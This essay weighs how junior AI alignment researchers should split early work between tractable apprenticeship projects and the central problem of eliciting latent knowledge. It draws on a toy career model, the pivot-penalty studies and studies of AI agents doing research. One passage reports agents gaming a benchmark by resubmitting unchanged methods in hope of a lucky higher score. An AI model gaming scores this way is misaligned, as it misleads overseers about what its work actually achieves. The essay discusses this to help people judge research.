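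Tao's comparison has a similar problem. He describes mathematical progress as cumulative, with even Wiles's proof building on decades of other people's work. Work on the unglamorous parts of number theory therefore often leads to progress on the famous ones. Critics of tractable alignment work deny that it leads to progress on anything central. If they are right, a student can learn from it how to run clean experiments without understanding any better how to define honest reporting.

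Wentworth bases his case for physicists mostly on his own experience, citing as an example the sort of people who attended ILIAD, an alignment theory conference. But physicists who looked at alignment and saw no way to make progress had little reason to attend, so he may be seeing only the successes. He may still be right that physics prepares people well. A careful test would be to give the same problem to physicists who had shown no interest in alignment.

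A junior researcher who starts on the central problem is practising the work she intends to do, so her skills don't need to transfer from another problem. Whether she improves depends on how much she can learn from her failures.

### What easy work does to judgment

Even a student whose skills carry over may also bring bad habits. Tao himself warns that very talented people who are used to easy success may not develop the patience that truly difficult problems require. If a student who has finished four probe studies in a year then spends six months on the central problem without results, she may conclude that she chose badly, even though six months without results is normal for such a problem.

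*Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* describes two opposite faults in researchers. Some never turn their abstract idea into something definite, while others do so too early, using whatever measure is to hand. A tractable project is a good cure for the first fault, because the student has to commit to a measure to finish, but it is likely to make the second worse. The probe student could easily come to treat "scores well on sentences whose truth we know" as her definition of honesty, because she spent the summer raising that score.

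Starting on the central problem also distorts judgment. The loss of scepticism that Tao describes is more dangerous when no experiment can correct it. A newcomer may also just learn to predict her mentor, as Barnett partly did with Soares. Doing both kinds of work gives a researcher some protection, because her experiments regularly prove her wrong and her reading on the central problem reminds her what they leave out.

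A mentor can also use exercises outside research to train judgment. *The Field of AI Alignment* mentions a workshop on Baba Is You, a puzzle game, in which people tried to solve levels on the first attempt. Like Wentworth's Carol, they apparently added a simplifying assumption very reliably and claimed that the problem was impossible without it. In a game, unlike in alignment, a player can soon find out that her assumption was wrong. That seems an easy way to help someone notice when she is making this mistake, although nobody has shown that the lesson carries over to her research.

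Wentworth also wants physicists who enter alignment to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, because he thinks the people around a researcher amplify whatever they already value. If he is right, a student's colleagues may affect her judgment more than her project does. A year of probe studies could prepare her better if her colleagues often argue about ELK than if they have stopped asking what the probes are for.

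### Whether people come back

Nobody seems to have counted how many newcomers start on tractable alignment work planning to move to the central problem later, or how many of them make the move. The survey of fellows' LinkedIn profiles records whether people stayed in AI safety, but not which problem they were working on or had meant to work on.

The best-documented movement is from the central problem to more tractable work. Most of the MIRI team made this move, so starting on the central problem doesn't keep people there either. Defenders of steering who worry about drift have to compare it with this loss, and they can't currently quantify either.

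In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers had changed topic by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the author's previous work. Across millions of papers, the further the author had moved, the less influential the new work tended to be. They found a similar pattern in patents. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades. Researchers may change topic because their old work was going badly, so Hill and colleagues also looked at unexpected events that pushed or pulled scientists into new areas, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. They found a substantial penalty there as well.

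The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the working paper's data but raised several doubts. The paper may have given too little attention to the benefits of changing topic, the rewards may arrive later, journals' preferences may have changed, and journals may be a worse measure than fields of how far a researcher has moved. Citations also measure what other researchers use, so if most of a field is working on the wrong problems, someone who moves to the right ones could incur the penalty and still have made the better choice.

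The penalty is compatible with the finding that protégés do best on original topics, because Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi compared a student's topics with her mentor's, while Hill and colleagues compared a researcher's new work with her own earlier work. A student who finds her own subject early and stays with it does well on both measures. For an apprenticeship, this favours choosing a project close to the central problem over one that is merely available, and moving on before she becomes a specialist in something else.

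It also counts against Wentworth's physicists, who would have to move further than anyone. They would need to be good enough to do well despite the penalty. That is possible, because the studies compare researchers with themselves or with similar people, not with new computer science graduates.

The main attraction of working on both problems at once is that the student never leaves the central one, so she doesn't have to return to it. She can still drift away from it gradually. If she sets aside Friday afternoons for it, she will probably give them up whenever a conference deadline is near. Scientific American's *Advice to a Young Mathematician* reports that Michael Atiyah, another eminent mathematician, advised people working on a big problem to manage how much they get sidetracked and not to lose heart over a slow start. After a slow year as a young man, he had gone to an older mathematician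 for advice and learned that the older man's first years had been disheartening too. That is some comfort to a newcomer with nothing to show for the first year, though again it comes from two people for whom things turned out well.

### How long an apprenticeship should last

Suppose a newcomer has T years in which her research can make a difference. She spends the first t on apprenticeship projects and the rest on the central problem. The value of her work on the central problem is then

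(1 − e^(−kt)) (T − t) e^(−dt).

The first factor is her skill when she switches, which rises from 0 toward 1 at a learning rate k. The second is the time she has left. The third is the chance that she has not drifted away before switching, at a drift rate d. All the numbers here are invented. With k = 0.5, she has 39 per cent of full skill after one year and 78 per cent after three. With d = 0.2, she has an 18 per cent chance of drifting away in any year.

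If she has ten years and there is no drift, the best length for her apprenticeship is about 3.0 years. If she has only three years, perhaps because she expects very capable AI by then, it is about 1.25 years. With ten years and drift at a rate of 0.2, the best length falls to about 1.9 years, and even with this shorter apprenticeship, nearly a third of the people who follow the plan never get to the central problem.

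In the ten-year case without drift, the exact date of the switch matters little. If she switches at any point between two and four years, she achieves at least 93 per cent of the maximum. But if she switches after six months, she gets less than 40 per cent, and if she first spends seven years on a physics doctorate and a postdoc, she gets a little over half. This is a reason to recruit physicists who have already finished their training, as Wentworth proposes, rather than to send new graduates to become physicists first.

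The weakest assumption is that work on the central problem teaches her nothing. Gillen, for one, would certainly deny it. We can add a rate c at which her skill keeps growing after the switch. The value becomes

[(T − t) − e^(−kt) (1 − e^(−c(T − t))) / c] e^(−dt).

| Years available | Rate of drift | How fast central work teaches, compared with tractable work | Best apprenticeship |
|---|---|---|---|
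| 10 | 0 | Not at all | 3.0 years |
| 3 | 0 | Not at all | 1.25 years |
| 10 | 0.2 | Not at all | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 0 | Half as fast | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 0.2 | Half as fast | None |
| 10 | 0 | Equally fast | None |

If a junior researcher learns as fast on the central problem as on tractable projects, an apprenticeship only wastes time. With drift at 0.2, she should start on the central problem at once as long as she learns there at least about 43 per cent as fast as she would on tractable projects. So the defenders of steering only have to claim that being stuck is a tolerable education and that drift is common.

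But a newcomer who makes no progress may have a c close to zero. Kwa and Gillen got very different amounts out of the same project, so the best length of apprenticeship may differ more between people than between schools of thought about alignment. A mentor who insists on the same length for everyone will be wrong about some of his students. He can learn more about a particular student by letting her try the central problem for a few weeks and then asking what she can do that she couldn't do before.

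The model also leaves out what a student gains from an apprenticeship besides skill, such as a paper and a reference. And it assigns no value to the work of someone who drifts away from the central problems. Wentworth thinks most tractable work contributes nothing, but the people doing it disagree.

### When AI does the junior work

The case for an apprenticeship assumes that there will still be tractable projects for juniors to do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much of this work AI agents can already do. They picked ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training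 method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. On all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

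The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. But junior researchers do a lot of this kind of work, and a student who spends the summer on it is now competing with agents that make about 150 attempts in two days.

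The experiment depended on having a score to raise. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with problems that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). So agents can do much of the work that would prepare a newcomer for ELK, but there is no comparable evidence that they can make progress on ELK itself. Even a good score can mislead when it takes a long time to show that an idea is right. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in his introduction to the interview *Terence Tao – Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* that a better theory can make worse predictions for decades, as Copernicus's circular orbits did. An agent that kept only what raised its score would have rejected Copernicus's theory.

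Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a whole research project. They gave agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, the questions behind two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credit per paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, and the authors liked their literature reviews. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

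The agents failed in ways that a supervisor of junior researchers would recognise. They began with ambitious hypotheses and dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have changed their approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model and got much the same result.

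Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Newer models were available by the time the study appeared. Before the results came in, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The remaining weaknesses may not last through the three years a mentor is planning for a student.

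For now, though, the agents can do the parts of a project that a tractable apprenticeship teaches most easily, but they are bad at deciding whether a question is worth asking, whether an answer is good enough and when to give up. Their help may make a finished project less useful as a credential. In the earlier funder example, finishing a tractable project doubled the odds that a researcher was strong. If agents raise the chances of finishing to 95 per cent for strong researchers and 90 per cent for weak ones, a funder who gives a researcher a 50 per cent chance of being strong would raise it only to 51 per cent after seeing her finished paper, and he would learn more by asking her which of the results she distrusts.

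Working with agents could speed up or slow down a student's learning. A student who lets an agent run the whole study practises little except giving instructions. One who writes down her predictions for twenty comparisons, has the agent run them overnight and checks the results in the morning may learn much faster than her predecessors did. In the original model, without drift, doubling the learning rate shortens the optimal apprenticeship in a ten-year period from 3.0 years to 2.2, and the student still finishes it with more skill. Halving the rate lengthens it to about 3.8 years. Neither study measured what people learn from working with agents.

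Automation may also reduce T. If agents will soon do most research that has a measurable result, a junior researcher who wants to contribute has less time to prepare, and the work left for her will be closer to the central problem. That strengthens the case for steering her there early, but less so if the same agents will soon be good at the central problem too, since her early start won't be worth much then either.

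### Choosing an apprenticeship project

An apprenticeship project should keep the feature that makes the central problem hard, in a form small enough to check. For ELK, that feature is tampering that the trainer can't detect. A student could build a toy world in which a simulated thief sometimes steals a diamond and tampers with the camera watching it. She would know when the tampering happened, but would train the model only on examples labelled from the camera footage. She would then test whether any method gets the model to report that the diamond is missing. Redwood Research published similar test sets in 2023, so she could compare her results with earlier ones.

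This project is nearer to the central problem than the original probe study, because its test includes cases that the trainer could not have labelled correctly, and she still gets an answer within weeks. It may also mislead her, since a method that works on a simulated thief might fail on a system clever enough to do its own tampering. She should list at the start which parts of ELK her toy world leaves out, and ask a researcher who cares about ELK to review the list.

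A junior researcher ought to make the important choices herself, even if she makes some of them badly. She can let an agent do the engineering she has already mastered, but she should do each kind of task by hand at least once, or she won't know what a suspicious result looks like. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. A student who has never seen scores vary by chance could easily miss that.

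Agents' failures also make good teaching material. Kirgis and colleagues have released the experts' reviews and much of the agents' work, and the human-written version of one of the two papers has since been published. A mentor could give a student the agent's version of that paper, ask her whether she would accept it and why, and then show her what the experts wrote. She would see the same afternoon how her judgment compared with theirs, and research rarely gives such clear feedback so quickly.

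Before the project starts, the student and her mentor should set a date for her to turn to the central problem and decide what she will do in the first week. Gillen planned to practise on similar but easier problems, which had the advantage of leading back to the problem he cared about. A student whose project is less closely related needs the date more. When it comes, the project will usually be going well, with an obvious follow-up and perhaps an offer to fund it. She may have good reasons to stay, but she should have to explain them to someone who remembers why she started.
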